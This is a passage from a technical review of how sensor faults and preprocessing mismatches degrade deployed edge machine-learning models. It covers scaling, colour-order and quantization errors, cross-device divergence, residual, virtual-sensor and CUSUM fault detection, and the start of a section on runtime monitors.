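| DLinear, a linear model | 0.438 | 0.548 | 1.25 |
| PatchTST, a transformer | 0.431 | 0.566 | 1.31 |
| Chronos-2, a large pretrained model | 0.496 | 0.718 | 1.45 |

The linear model, DLinear, lost less accuracy than the transformer, PatchTST, or the large pretrained model, Chronos-2. The recurrent network was the least sensitive of the four, partly because its forecasts were poor to begin with, and DLinear had the lowest error under faults. These faults were also simulated, and Windmann and colleagues caution that the ranking may differ for the recorded faults of a particular system. The ranking can also change with the task. When the same models had to forecast only the electrical transformer's oil temperature over the same period, noise and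 reduced gain were the most damaging faults, instead of frozen or missing readings, and Chronos-2 degraded less than either PatchTST or DLinear.

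## Software faults between the sensor and the model

The team that trains a model usually writes its input code on a workstation, and another team rewrites that code for the phone or circuit board that will run the model. If the two versions differ, the model can receive wrong data even when the sensor works, as happened with the mistaken range setting on the pump. In *ML-EXRAY*, an early study of the problem, Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues (2021) collected common mistakes of this kind from engineers who ship such products. Often the second team never learns what the first team's code did. The training framework may scale the pixel values in a step that even the model's author doesn't know about.

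### Mismatches in the input

A camera records each colour of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. MobileNet, a family of small image classifiers, takes these numbers scaled to the range −1 to 1, while another classifier, DenseNet, takes them scaled to 0 to 1. If an app applies DenseNet's scaling to MobileNet's input, white is still 1, but black becomes 0 instead of −1 and mid-grey becomes 0.5 instead of 0. This is equivalent to applying a gain of 0.5 and an offset of 0.5 to the correct input. The model still recognises some of what is in the washed-out picture, so a developer who tries the app on a few objects may not notice the fault.

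Models also differ in the colour order they expect. MobileNet takes red, green, blue, while VGG, an older classifier, takes blue, green, red. If the software supplies the wrong order, red and blue are swapped, and a ripe tomato appears blue. Phones can also deliver a picture on its side, with a separate data field that records which way is up. An app that ignores this field passes a rotated picture to the model.

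Resizing can cause a subtler problem, because different methods can produce quite different fine patterns in the model's input. Suppose the software shrinks a row of four pixels with values 0, 200, 200 and 0 to a single pixel. Averaging all four gives 100, but bilinear resizing, a common default, uses only the two nearest the centre and gives 200.

Similar faults affect sound and motion data. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (Muthu, 2026), an industry white paper, mentions audio software that clips loud peaks and drivers that make unrequested changes to the sample format or rate. If a motion model is built for 100 samples a second but receives 200, a window of 100 samples covers half a second instead of one. A 20 Hz vibration then completes ten cycles in the window, and the model treats it as 10 Hz.

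Qiu and colleagues measured how much software faults degrade image classifiers on two Android phones. They ran several classifiers on stored pictures and introduced one fault at a time.

| Fault | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| Bilinear resizing instead of averaging | 1–3% |
| Red and blue swapped | 7–19% |
| Pixels scaled to the wrong range | up to 20% |
| Picture rotated by 90° | 21–39% |

Rotation did the most harm, even though the training data for most of these models included randomly rotated and flipped pictures. Object detectors lost less accuracy, at most 4% from wrong colours or scaling. Two speech models lost a lot of accuracy when the app scaled the spectrogram, a picture of the sound's frequencies over time, differently from the training code.

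The loss from resizing is not always small. *SysNoise* (2023) tested more than 20 models with four image decoders, 11 resizing methods and other differences between standard software packages. Accuracy fell by up to 9.97% in classification and 10.67% in object detection. Training on deliberately varied images, a common remedy for other kinds of noise, helped little. Larger models tended to lose less accuracy than smaller ones of the same family, which puts devices that can run only small models at a disadvantage.

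Resizing does far more damage when it changes a picture's proportions. In *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, Gao, Hart and Sullivan (2026) trained a network to measure fetal heads in hospital ultrasound images, then ran it on images from a $1,350 handheld probe. The handheld images are tall, and the network expects wide ones. Squeezing them to fit compressed the head about 2.3 times along one axis and gave an average error of 49.45 mm, on heads about 312 mm in circumference. When the software kept the proportions, the error was 16.12 mm. On hospital images it was 2.34 mm, so the squeezing accounts for 33 of the 47 mm of added error, or about 70%, though Gao and colleagues put its share at about a third. The study had only 18 patients, and some of the remaining error came from comparing two different scans of the same head. Against a hand tracing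 of the handheld image itself, the network was off by 10.48 mm.

### Why the program keeps running

The software that runs a model typically checks only the shape and number type of the input, for instance 224 by 224 pixels with three decimal numbers each. An image with swapped colour channels or a square image turned on its side passes that check. If the model expects values from −1 to 1 but receives values from 0 to 1, even a range check would accept them.

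Programmers call such faults silent bugs, as opposed to crash bugs, which stop the program. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) argues that no universal test can catch them all, because the correct result depends on the context. For example, an input between 0 and 1 is right for DenseNet but wrong for MobileNet, and it is impossible to tell from the values alone which model they are meant for.

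### An 8-bit range that is too narrow or too wide

Quantization, the conversion of decimal numbers to 8-bit integers, needs a range setting as well. In the simplest form, which Qiu and colleagues give, it maps everything between a chosen minimum and maximum onto 256 whole numbers:

q = round(255 · (x − min) / (max − min))

x′ = min + (max − min) · q / 255

x is the original value, q is the integer from 0 to 255, and x′ is the value that q represents. An int8 model may store q − 128 instead, which does not change the result.

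Suppose an engineer sets the pump's range from a short recording in which the vibration stayed within ±2 g. A later peak of 1 g gives q = 191, which represents 0.996 g and is close enough. A peak of 3 g gives 319, which is more than 8 bits can hold, so the software clips it to 255 and the model receives it as 2 g. This is saturation caused by software instead of the sensor. The result could be worse without clipping, because software that keeps only the lowest eight bits of 319 would set q to 63 and turn the 3 g peak into about −1 g.

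A range that is too wide loses detail. If the recording contains one hard knock and the engineer chooses ±16 g, each step is about 0.125 g. Vibrations of 0.52 g and 0.60 g both become 132, whereas the narrow range would put them five steps apart.

The same formula applies to the values inside the network, where the conversion tool sets the ranges from sample inputs. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, compared two conversion tools on the object detector DETR. Both converted the first part of the network to 8 bits and left most of the rest in floating point. One tool set each range by the most extreme value in 100 sample pictures, so a single unusual picture could stretch it, and the detector's score fell by 36.9%. The other used a moving average, and the score hardly changed. Shin attributes the difference to the ranges after ruling out other explanations. This is weaker evidence than a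 test that changed only the ranges.

A chip's software may also ignore the ranges it receives. Shin ran an image classifier with preset 8-bit ranges on a Qualcomm chip, and the chip's software discarded them. The model compiled and ran without an error message, but its accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%. Qualcomm's own conversion tool restored accuracy to 73.5%. Software for a chip from another maker, DEEPX, would not build the same kind of file, which is much safer because the faulty model can't be deployed.

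### How ML-EXray finds a mismatch

Qiu and colleagues' tool, ML-EXray, runs the same data through two pipelines and looks for the step where their results start to differ. The developer first adds a few lines of code to the app, around the preprocessing steps and the call to the model. While the app runs, this code records inputs, outputs, running time and memory use. It can also record readings from other sensors, such as the phone's orientation sensor.

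A workstation then replays the recorded data through a reference pipeline, a version that the developer trusts. Qiu and colleagues adapted theirs from each model's original training code. If the device is less accurate than the reference, ML-EXray compares the two layer by layer. For each layer, it divides the root-mean-square difference between the two outputs by the layer's output range, so that layers on different scales are comparable. A difference at the model's input suggests a fault in the preprocessing, and a sudden jump in the difference at a later layer suggests a fault in that layer's operation.

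Short tests called assertions then check for particular causes. The assertion for colour order swaps the red and blue channels in the device's picture and compares it with the reference again. If the two now match, the app had the channels in the wrong order.

An 8-bit version of MobileNet v2 produced useless output on a Pixel 4 phone. A layer-by-layer comparison with a reference version showed that their outputs diverged sharply at the second layer, because of a faulty routine in TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running models on small devices. The same method traced a MobileNet v3 model's 0% accuracy to its average-pooling layers. TensorFlow's developers had not known about either fault.

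Correcting the faults that ML-EXray found raised accuracy by up to 30%. Basic logging added up to 3 milliseconds per frame and 4 MB of memory. Recording every layer took between 14 and 114 seconds and up to 478 MB of storage, so developers do it as a separate test. A phone can spare these resources, but 4 MB is 16 times the working memory of a microcontroller with 256 KB.

The method depends on the reference pipeline being correct. If both pipelines are built on the same wrong assumption about scaling, their outputs agree and the method misses the error. Qiu and colleagues also introduced the preprocessing faults themselves and replayed stored pictures, so their figures show how much harm each fault does but give little evidence of how often it occurs in products.

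### One model on different chips

The workstation and the device usually have different processors, and this alone can change an 8-bit model's answers. Shin ran the same file of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on several processors with 1,000 pictures. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, every pair compared gave the same 1,000 answers. With 8-bit integers, two processors agreed on all 1,000 if they used the same kernel (the low-level routine that multiplies and adds the integers), but on only 958 to 965 if they used different ones. The sums are exact, but each kernel rescales and rounds them differently. Overall accuracy barely changed because about as many answers became right as became wrong.

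Other systems have also produced different outputs on different devices. The developers of a video codec expected 8-bit integers to make its outputs agree across Apple, Intel and Qualcomm devices, but according to *MLVC* (2026), the outputs still diverged in most combinations. Even the 32-bit outputs differed slightly in two software packages, so other systems may not achieve the perfect agreement that Shin found. In *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026), one small language model answered 224 of 1,999 questions differently on a Mac and on a circuit board, and another answered 56 differently. When the researchers repeated 20 of these questions for each model, every disagreement recurred.

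A replay test that required identical answers would therefore flag about 40 pictures in 1,000 on Shin's processors even if there were no bug. Two different computers in a car that check each other's 8-bit results would produce the same false alarms.

### Different cameras and later updates

Phones process a picture before any app receives it, and each phone model processes it differently. Muthu cites a study by Cidon and colleagues in which 14–17% of images received conflicting classifications on different phones.

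Olivares, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled-illumination smartphone imaging for quantitative turbidity measurement and cross-device transfer*, trained a model to estimate how cloudy water is from pictures taken with a Samsung phone in a box with fixed lighting, then tested it on a Huawei phone's pictures of 103 of the same samples. Accuracy was about the same for both phones in fairly clear water. In the cloudiest samples, at 20 to 50 units, the average error was 2.6 units with the Samsung and 19.1 with the Huawei. The researchers found a preprocessing fault, a 90° rotation, but correcting it lowered the Huawei's overall error only from 6.98 to 6.46. The Samsung used fixed exposure settings and the Huawei chose its own, which may explain part of the remaining error.

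Sometimes a quick correction is enough. *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026) describes a circuit board whose camera uses only a narrow range of greys. On road pictures reduced to that contrast, the model scored 47.7% and 67.0% on two test sets. Stretching the contrast raised both scores to about 78% and takes an estimated 0.15 milliseconds. Stretching from the darkest to the brightest pixel fails when a lamp is in view, because the lamp sets the top of the range and leaves little contrast for the rest of the picture, so the designers ignore the most extreme pixel values when setting the range.

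A software update can change how sensor data is processed long after a model is deployed. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* reports a case from breast screening in Scotland. Researchers ran a commercial cancer-detection program on three years of stored X-ray images and counted how many women it would have recalled for further tests. The monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% at first, then jumped to between 23.8% and 38.6%, although the program had not changed. According to data stored with the images, the jumps coincided with a software upgrade on the X-ray machines. The human reader's recall rate hardly changed. With a separate decision threshold for each software version, the program's overall recall rate was 13.0%, and it flagged 91.4% of the cancers that screening had found.

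Hospitals will often face this problem. In *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) examined 498 machines in the UK and found up to seven software versions running on a single model of machine. Google's screening program also needed new thresholds when it went on trial at 12 sites, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026).

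Some software updates improve the data. Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of updated imaging software*, studied ultrasound measurements of how fast a wave travels through a breast lump, which indicates its stiffness. New software raised the average reading for the same lumps from about 3 m/s to nearly 5 m/s. With the new readings, two models separated malignant from benign lumps better than before, and a third did worse. However, the study mainly measured how well each model ranks patients, which doesn't depend on the decision threshold. A model that ranks patients better could still raise far more false alarms if its threshold stayed the same.

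### Faults that both pipelines share

A reference pipeline can reveal only faults that arise after the point where logging begins. A replay that started from the finished X-ray image would have missed the change caused by the Scottish upgrade, because both pipelines would have received the same newly processed image. A replay of logged camera images would miss a dirty lens for the same reason.

Testing the earlier stages requires a known object in front of the sensor. UK hospitals routinely X-ray a phantom, a test object with breast-like structures inside. Mackenzie and colleagues show two images of the same phantom, taken on the same machine before and after an update, and the second has visibly more contrast. They caution that the software may process real breast tissue differently from the phantom. This kind of test isn't available for a camera on a lamp post, which has no known object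 in view.

A small device could still test its own software by storing one test picture with the correct result and running it again after every update. Shin's 8-bit results were identical in 30 repeat runs, so on an unchanged processor any difference would mean that the software had changed. The device can also check simple statistics on live input. A running minimum takes a few bytes, and if a thousand varied frames for MobileNet contain no negative value, the scaling is almost certainly wrong. This check would not detect swapped colours or rotation, which move pixel values without altering them.

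To detect a dirty lens, the device needs a monitor that responds to how the image affects the model. *QUTE* (2024) describes one for microcontrollers and gives a fogged lens as an example of a fault it should catch. *SNAP-UQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that predicts the values in a few of the network's layers from the layers before them and treats a large prediction error as a warning. It needs a few tens of kilobytes of storage and about 2% more computation. On corrupted test data, it gave a wrong answer a higher warning score than a right one about nine times in ten.

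Either dirt or a software fault can cause such a warning, and replaying a recorded picture can help narrow down the cause. If the device and a trusted reference produce the same model input from that picture, the preprocessing after the point of recording is sound, and an engineer can check the lens, the camera's own processing or the model.

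## Detecting a faulty sensor by comparing measurements

Replaying a recorded picture tests the software but not the sensor that took it. A device can check a sensor in use by comparing its readings with fixed limits, another sensor's readings or a prediction. In engineering, detection means noticing that some sensor is faulty, isolation means working out which one, and accommodation means replacing or discounting its readings so that the system can keep running.

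### Checks on a single signal

The simplest checks need one sensor and a few bytes of memory. The table shows four of them for a thermometer that takes ten readings a second on the pump's bearing.

| Check | Alarm condition | Faults it detects | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Below −40 °C or above 125 °C | A broken wire that sends the reading to its limit | Any wrong value between the limits |
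| Rate of change | More than 2 °C between two readings | Spikes, large sudden offsets | Drift, or an offset that began while the device was off |
| Frozen value | No change in 50 readings | A stuck value | A dead sensing element whose electronics still add noise |
| Missing message | No new reading for 0.3 s | Lost packets, a dead sensor | Software that resends the last value with a new time stamp |

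A rate-of-change check responds only when the reading jumps. Once the reading settles at its new level, the changes between readings are small again, so the device has to store the alarm. Liljenzin (2024), in *Characterization & Anomaly Detection in Radio Sensors*, found a similar effect in tests on temperature sensors from Ericsson's radio equipment. With windows of 12 readings, few of the eight detectors could still detect an offset once the whole window came after the jump. The simplest detector did well because it also compared each window with the previous one.

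That detector's frozen-value check uses the other sensors to avoid false alarms. It raises an alarm only if exactly one of the eight sensors has kept the same value for the last half of the window, because if several readings are constant, the temperature itself may well be constant.

None of the four checks in the table can detect a slow drift or a constant offset if the readings stay within the normal range. Detecting either one requires a second source of information because of the identification problem.

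### Two sensors, three sensors and a shared cause

Suppose two thermometers on the same bearing read 61 °C and 64 °C, and each has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. If both were working, the difference between their readings would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 °C, so a gap of 3 °C very likely means at least one is faulty. The two readings alone can't show which. If a third thermometer reads 61.3 °C, the one reading 64 °C is probably the faulty one. The system can also use the middle of the three readings, since an outlier is always the highest or lowest.

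Extra sensors add cost, weight and power consumption, and they can fail together. Darvishi, Ciuonzo and colleagues (2020), in *Sensor-Fault Detection, Isolation and Accommodation for Digital Twins via Modular Data-Driven Architecture*, consider simultaneous failure the more important problem, since redundant sensors usually work in the same harsh conditions.

If each of three sensors has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year, and they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail in the same year is about 3 in a million. If one failure in 20 has a cause that affects all three, such as water in a shared housing, that adds 50 in a million, about 17 times the risk from independent failures. A fourth identical sensor would not reduce this added risk.

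If two of three sensors fail in the same way, a majority vote rejects the working one, and if all three do, there is no disagreement to detect. The faulty glucose sensors came from a single production line, so three sensors from that line might have given the same low reading. Sensors that work on different principles, or at least come from different batches, share fewer causes of failure.

### Comparing a reading with a prediction

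A model can replace the extra sensor. On the pump, motor current and room temperature largely determine how warm the bearing should be, so the model can predict the thermometer's reading from them. The residual is the actual reading minus the prediction.

A residual is suspicious if it is large compared with how much it normally varies. If the thermometer's noise and the prediction's error are independent, with standard deviations of 0.3 °C and 0.4 °C, their variances add up to 0.25 °C², so the residual has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. Dividing the residual by this standard deviation gives the normalised residual z. A reading 1.5 °C above the prediction therefore has z = 3.

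If the residuals are normally distributed, an alarm set at z above 3 or below −3 would go off for 0.27% of fault-free readings. At ten readings a second, that is about 97 false alarms an hour.

A Kalman filter makes such predictions continuously. It holds an estimate of the system's state, for example the bearing's temperature and how fast it is rising, and the variance of that estimate. At each step the filter predicts the next reading from a model of the system, calculates the residual and uses part of it to correct the estimate. It also calculates how much the residual should vary, which the normalisation requires.

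With several sensors, the test combines all the residuals into one number:

d² = rᵀ S⁻¹ r

Here r is the list of residuals and S is the matrix of variances and covariances that the filter expects. If the residuals are independent, d² is the sum of the squared z values. If there is no fault, the model is correct and the noise is normal, d² follows a chi-square distribution, whose limits are in standard tables. Under these conditions, d² exceeds 10.8 on average once in 1,000 readings with one sensor. The corresponding limits are 13.8 with two sensors and 16.3 with three.

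The covariances matter because a prediction error can affect several residuals at once. Suppose two thermometers sit side by side on the bearing and their residuals have a correlation of 0.8. If both read two standard deviations too high, d² is 4.4, below the limit of 13.8, because a slightly wrong prediction would explain both readings. If one reads two standard deviations too high and the other two too low, d² is 40, which exceeds the limit. Checking each thermometer separately against a limit of 3 standard deviations would flag neither case.

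The test is reliable only if the filter's assumptions are accurate. If the true standard deviation of the residuals is twice the value the filter uses, a limit set at 3 standard deviations is actually at 1.5, and 13% of fault-free readings exceed it. Building an accurate model also takes expert knowledge of the system. Darvishi and colleagues give this as a reason to learn the prediction from data instead.

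### Virtual sensors that learn from data

A virtual sensor learns to estimate one sensor's reading from the others. *Machine learning techniques for structural health monitoring* (Smarsly, Dragos and Wiggenbrock, 2016) describes neural networks that do this on small devices in a wireless system for measuring a structure's vibrations. In laboratory tests, the networks detected injected sensor faults without a central computer.

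Darvishi and colleagues at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, with partners, developed a system that detects, isolates and accommodates sensor faults in three stages. In the first, each sensor that might fail has a virtual sensor, a small neural network that estimates its reading from the present and ten previous readings of all the other sensors. The second stage calculates the residuals, which are the differences between the actual readings and these estimates. In the third, another small network takes the present and ten previous residuals of all the sensors that might fail and gives each of these sensors a fault score between 0 and 1. If the highest score exceeds a threshold, the system declares that sensor faulty and replaces its reading with the virtual sensor's estimate.

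The last network is needed because one fault changes several residuals. For example, three thermometers in a well-stirred tank might each have a virtual sensor that averages the other two. If thermometer A reads 3 °C too high, its residual is +3 °C. The error also raises the estimates for B and C by 1.5 °C, so their residuals are both −1.5 °C. With an alarm limit of 1 °C, all three thermometers would seem faulty, but the pattern of residuals suggests that A is the faulty one.

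For five sensors, all of which may fail, the whole system has about 3,500 weights. At four bytes each, these take up 14 kilobytes, which a microcontroller can hold. The same design for 100 sensors would have more than a million weights, because each virtual sensor takes input from all the other sensors. Darvishi and colleagues suggest using only the most closely correlated sensors as inputs. *Deep Recurrent Graph Convolutional Architecture for Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation, and Accommodation* describes a later system designed for large networks.

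The NTNU team tested their system on three public datasets. One contains a year of hourly readings from five gas sensors beside a road in an Italian city. Another has six hours of readings from four wireless thermometers, and the third comes from an electric motor on a test bench. The team added sudden offsets ("hard" faults) and drifts that rise to a fixed level ("soft" faults). The faults reached 20–40% of the sensor's range in the training data, or only 0.4 to 1.5 °C for the wireless thermometers.

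| Data | Fault | Faults detected | False alarms | Average correct classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas sensors | Offset | 95.2% | 1.1% | 91.3% |
| Gas sensors | Drift | 93.1% | 7.0% | 90.6% |
| Wireless thermometers | Offset | 97.3% | 0.2% | 89.8% |
| Wireless thermometers | Drift | 95.0% | 2.1% | 86.0% |
| Motor | Offset | 99.9% | 7.4% | 89.0% |
| Motor | Drift | 97.0% | 2.0% | 81.1% |

These figures depend on the threshold, which the researchers chose to maximize the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. That choice gives equal weight to a percentage point of either. The motor data have a reading every 15 seconds, so a false-alarm rate of 7.4% means about 18 false alarms an hour, which no operator would tolerate.

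A comparison with two older methods used much stricter thresholds. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, or about one false alarm every eight hours, the system detected 58.1% of the weak offsets on the motor, while the older methods detected 34.9% and 15.9%. Small faults were harder to detect than large ones, since the system detected 99.8% of offsets of 60–90% of the range.

### Matching patterns on a drone

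Comparing related sensors can reveal a fault without a prediction of the exact reading. In *Real-Time Sensor Fault Detection in Drones*, Roshanski, Roshanski and Kalech (2024) compare the type and size of changes in different signals. They recorded 11 measurements from a military quadcopter's accelerometer, gyroscope, magnetometer, barometer and thermometer over 30 flights totalling about 17 hours.

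Their best method first looks for a signal that stays constant, drifts or jumps within a window of 6 to 20 seconds. These patterns can also occur without a fault. For instance, a drone that turns sharply produces jumps in several signals. The method therefore checks the signals that normally correlate with the suspicious one. It uses a record from earlier flights of which patterns occur together and how large they usually are. For example, one signal may normally drift with a slope between −5 and 5 while another fluctuates within a range of 2 to 4. If no correlated signal shows a pattern that matches this record, the method classifies the sensor as faulty.

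The method detected 98% of the injected faults and identified the faulty sensor, with false alarms in 0.03% of windows. For non-overlapping 10-second windows, that is about one false alarm every nine hours of flight. A simpler version detected the fewest faults. It relearned the correlations from the first half of every window, and unrelated signals can appear correlated for a few seconds.

The recorded flights contained no real sensor faults, so the researchers simulated them. Many of the simulated faults were large. The drifts had the steepest slope seen in that sensor's data, and the jumps were as large as the sensor could produce, so the 98% is little evidence of performance on small faults.

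### When simple statistics are enough

Liljenzin compared simple and learned detectors on the same data. The data were 48 hours of two-minute averages from sets of eight temperature sensors, with six kinds of fault injected. The simplest detector calculates the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of each window and raises an alarm if any of them differs too much from its value in the previous window. Liljenzin concludes that simple methods perform as well as more advanced machine learning in most cases, and sometimes better.

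With windows of 12 readings, the simple detector identified the faulty sensor for roughly 85% of the offsets, compared with about 75% for an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences. The LSTM was much better on drift, at around 70% against less than 20%, but it raised false alarms in about a quarter of the fault-free windows. The simple detector raised them in just over a tenth, which is still about three false alarms an hour because a new window begins every two minutes.

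The offsets suited the simple detector because all of them were at least 3 °C, and at this window length it raised the alarm when the minimum or maximum changed by about 2.6 °C. It would usually have missed an offset of 1 °C. The result is still a good reason to try the simple method first, particularly on a small device, and to check how much any learned detector improves on it.

### Adding up small deviations with CUSUM

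If a fault shifts the residual by one standard deviation, no single reading looks unusual. A hundred readings that average one standard deviation too high, however, are almost impossible without a fault, provided that their errors are independent. The cumulative sum algorithm, or CUSUM, adds up this evidence as it arrives. In the form given in *Quickest Change Detection in Adaptive Censoring Sensor Networks* (2015), it needs only one stored number, C:

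Cₖ = max(0, Cₖ₋₁ + ln(p₁(xₖ)/p₀(xₖ)))

Here p₀(x) is the probability density of the reading x without the fault, and p₁(x) is its density with the fault. The logarithm is positive when the reading is more likely with the fault than without it. C starts at 0, and the alarm sounds when C reaches a threshold h. For normalised residuals z and an upward shift of one standard deviation, the logarithm is z − 0.5. If the residuals are 0.2, −0.7, 1.4, 0.9 and 1.6, C takes the values 0, 0, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.4. The lower limit of 0 prevents C from becoming negative during a long fault-free period, which would delay the detection of a later fault.

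*Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) explains that CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average detection delay of all methods with the same average time between false alarms. This holds when the readings are independent and their distributions before and after the fault are known.

Suppose a car's sensor gives ten independent readings a second, and the designer accepts one false alarm per 1,000 hours, or 36 million readings. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives a lower limit of e^h readings for the average time to a false alarm, where h is the alarm threshold. Setting e^h to 36 million gives h = ln(36,000,000) ≈ 17.4.

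The delay is the evidence needed divided by the average evidence per reading, a relation that *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) describes for language models. After the shift, z averages 1, so each reading adds 0.5 on average. The alarm takes about 17.4/0.5 ≈ 35 readings, or 3.5 seconds. At 30 m/s, the car travels more than 100 metres in that time.

A limit on single readings would detect a shift much more slowly. To get the same rate of false alarms, the designer would have to set the limit at 5.4 standard deviations, and a shift of one standard deviation would then take about six hours on average to trigger it.

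CUSUM detects a larger shift much sooner, because the evidence per reading grows with the square of the shift's size. In the next table, h stays at 17.4 and the designer has tuned CUSUM to each shift.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Evidence per reading | Delay | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 13.9 s | 418 m |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 s | 104 m |
| 2 | 2 | 0.9 s | 26 m |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.4 s | 12 m |

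A designer rarely knows the size of the shift in advance. If CUSUM expects a shift of one standard deviation and the real one is half that size, each reading adds nothing to the running sum on average. The alarm then depends on chance fluctuations and takes about 34 seconds instead of 14.

Reducing false alarms adds comparatively little delay. Allowing one per 10,000 hours instead of one per 1,000 raises h by 2.3 and adds less than half a second to the delay for a shift of one standard deviation. The limit e^h is also conservative. A closer approximation gives a threshold of about 15.5 for one false alarm per 1,000 hours, which shortens the delay by about four readings.

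One false alarm per 1,000 hours may still be too many. According to *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*, the time to a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution, so the risk is about 0.1% in every hour of driving. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive for an hour a day would therefore have about ten false alarms a day.

Monitoring more sensors requires a higher threshold, which delays detection further. *A Quantum Speedup in Localizing Transmission Loss Change in Optical Networks* (2025) shows that when n independent CUSUMs run side by side with threshold h, the guaranteed average time to the first false alarm falls to e^h/(n + 1). To keep the same guarantee with 20 sensors, the threshold has to rise from 17.4 to 20.4, which increases the delay from 35 to 41 readings.

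### Why correlated readings slow detection

Readings a tenth of a second apart are rarely independent. A gust of wind or a passing load can push many of them in the same direction, and CUSUM then counts one disturbance many times. In Liljenzin's temperature data, a statistical test rejected independence between neighbouring windows for the mean, minimum and maximum, but not for the variance.

Suppose each residual has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous one, and the correlation halves with every further step. If the designer ignores the correlation and keeps the threshold at 17.4, false alarms come every few minutes instead of every 1,000 hours.

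Predicting each residual from the previous one leaves independent errors, so CUSUM can use them with the threshold of 17.4. However, each reading then provides only a third as much evidence of a lasting shift, so the delay rises from 35 to about 104 readings, or 10 seconds, during which the car travels more than 300 metres. With a correlation of 0.9, each reading provides a nineteenth of the evidence, and the delay exceeds a minute. Sampling faster hardly helps, because readings closer together are more strongly correlated.

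### A drift slow enough to learn

Many predictors drift along with the sensor they are supposed to check. Suppose a device updates its prediction by moving it 1% of the way towards each new reading. Under steady drift, the residual settles at the drift per reading divided by 0.01. At ten readings a second, an upward drift of 0.1 °C a day produces a residual of about 0.00001 °C. After 100 days the sensor reads 10 °C too high, but the residual is still far below the noise. CUSUM also misses the drift, because it subtracts much more than this residual at every step.

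A Kalman filter can produce the same error if it models the drift as a change in the system's state. Darvishi and colleagues criticise a method for thermometers in sewer pipes on similar grounds, because it forecasts each reading from the same sensor's earlier ones.

Their own virtual sensors don't use readings from the sensor being checked, so the whole 10 °C drift would appear in the residual. This works only while the other sensors stay accurate and nobody retrains the virtual sensor on recent data, because it would then learn to predict the drifted readings as normal.

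The published tests cover much faster drifts. The drifts in Liljenzin's thesis are 6–9 °C an hour, and the NTNU team's thermometer and motor data come from recordings of six hours or less. A method that detects such drifts may still miss one that takes months.

### A virtual sensor with a faulty input

In the tank with three thermometers, suppose that A and B both read 3 °C too high and C is correct. The residuals are +1.5 for A and B and −3 for C. A system that picks the residual with the largest magnitude will flag C as faulty and replace its correct reading with one that is 3 °C too high. Darvishi and colleagues left simultaneous faults for later work.

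A single faulty input can make an estimate badly wrong. In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) tested six types of model on nine datasets, with tasks such as estimating a battery's charge or a tyre's temperature. They corrupted one input at a time with ten kinds of fault, each at 20 levels of severity. Offset faults shifted the input by up to three standard deviations of its normal variation.

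Every model did worse than simply predicting the training-data average for at least one combination of fault, input and severity. In one case, an offset in the pulse signal, one of six inputs, caused large errors in a neural network's heart-rate estimates. Models built from many small decision trees performed well with faulty inputs. Three training methods made a transformer, a type of neural network, more robust, but each reduced its accuracy on fault-free data. The ranking of the models varied between datasets, so a designer has to test a virtual sensor on the system where it will be used.

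Accommodation therefore requires checking the virtual sensor's inputs as well as the sensor it replaces. Once the system declares a sensor faulty, it should stop using that sensor's reading in the other virtual sensors. Using the estimate there instead is imperfect, because the estimate comes from the same remaining sensors and adds no new information.

Isolation is harder still when the faulty part has no sensor of its own and the available sensors respond only after the effects have spread. *Reconstruction-Based Diagnosis through Gödel-Regularized Virtual Observability* (Niggemann, Ehrhardt and Diedrich, 2026) uses virtual sensors to reconstruct the missing quantities. The system learns normal behaviour from fault-free data and relies on outside knowledge of which quantities each fault affects. It then finds the likely root causes by comparing when each deviation began. For example, if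 a valve sticks and the flow changes before the temperature does, that order suggests the valve is at fault.

### A real event that looks like a fault

The people who recorded the wireless thermometer data created real disturbances by using a kettle to raise the temperature and humidity around two of the sensors. Darvishi and colleagues removed the data from these disturbances before training and testing their system, so their false-alarm rates do not measure how it would respond to a rare event.

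Replacing a suspect reading with a prediction could be dangerous if the reading is correct. Suppose a fire starts next to one of four thermometers in a room, and that thermometer's reading rises to 60 °C while the others still show 21 °C. A virtual sensor trained on ordinary days predicts about 21 °C, so the system treats the large residual as a fault and replaces the correct reading with the prediction. A majority vote would also reject the correct reading. Similarly, the drone method can flag a manoeuvre as a fault if the earlier flights contained nothing like it.

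More training data helps only if it includes such events, and dangerous ones are rare. A sensor that measures a different quantity is more useful. Detecting smoke near the hot thermometer would support its reading, whereas a fourth thermometer on the far side of the room would only add to the majority against it. Until such evidence is available, the device can keep the raw reading alongside the estimate and report the disagreement. When a reading would indicate danger if correct, the device should sound the alarm before classifying the sensor as faulty.

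## Detecting inputs the model cannot handle

Comparing measurements requires a second source of information, which a device with a single camera often lacks. A runtime monitor, a component that checks a model during operation and can reject its predictions, must then use the image itself or the network's response to it.

### Three checks that can disagree

Suppose a camera on a landing aircraft feeds a network that marks the runway in each picture. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three types of monitor for such a system. An ODD monitor checks whether the system is working under its stated operating conditions. An OOD monitor checks whether the picture resembles the training data. An OMS monitor looks for signs that this particular network has misread this particular picture. Perfect monitors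 of the three types would disagree about each of these pictures:

| Picture | ODD | OOD | OMS |
|---|---|---|---|
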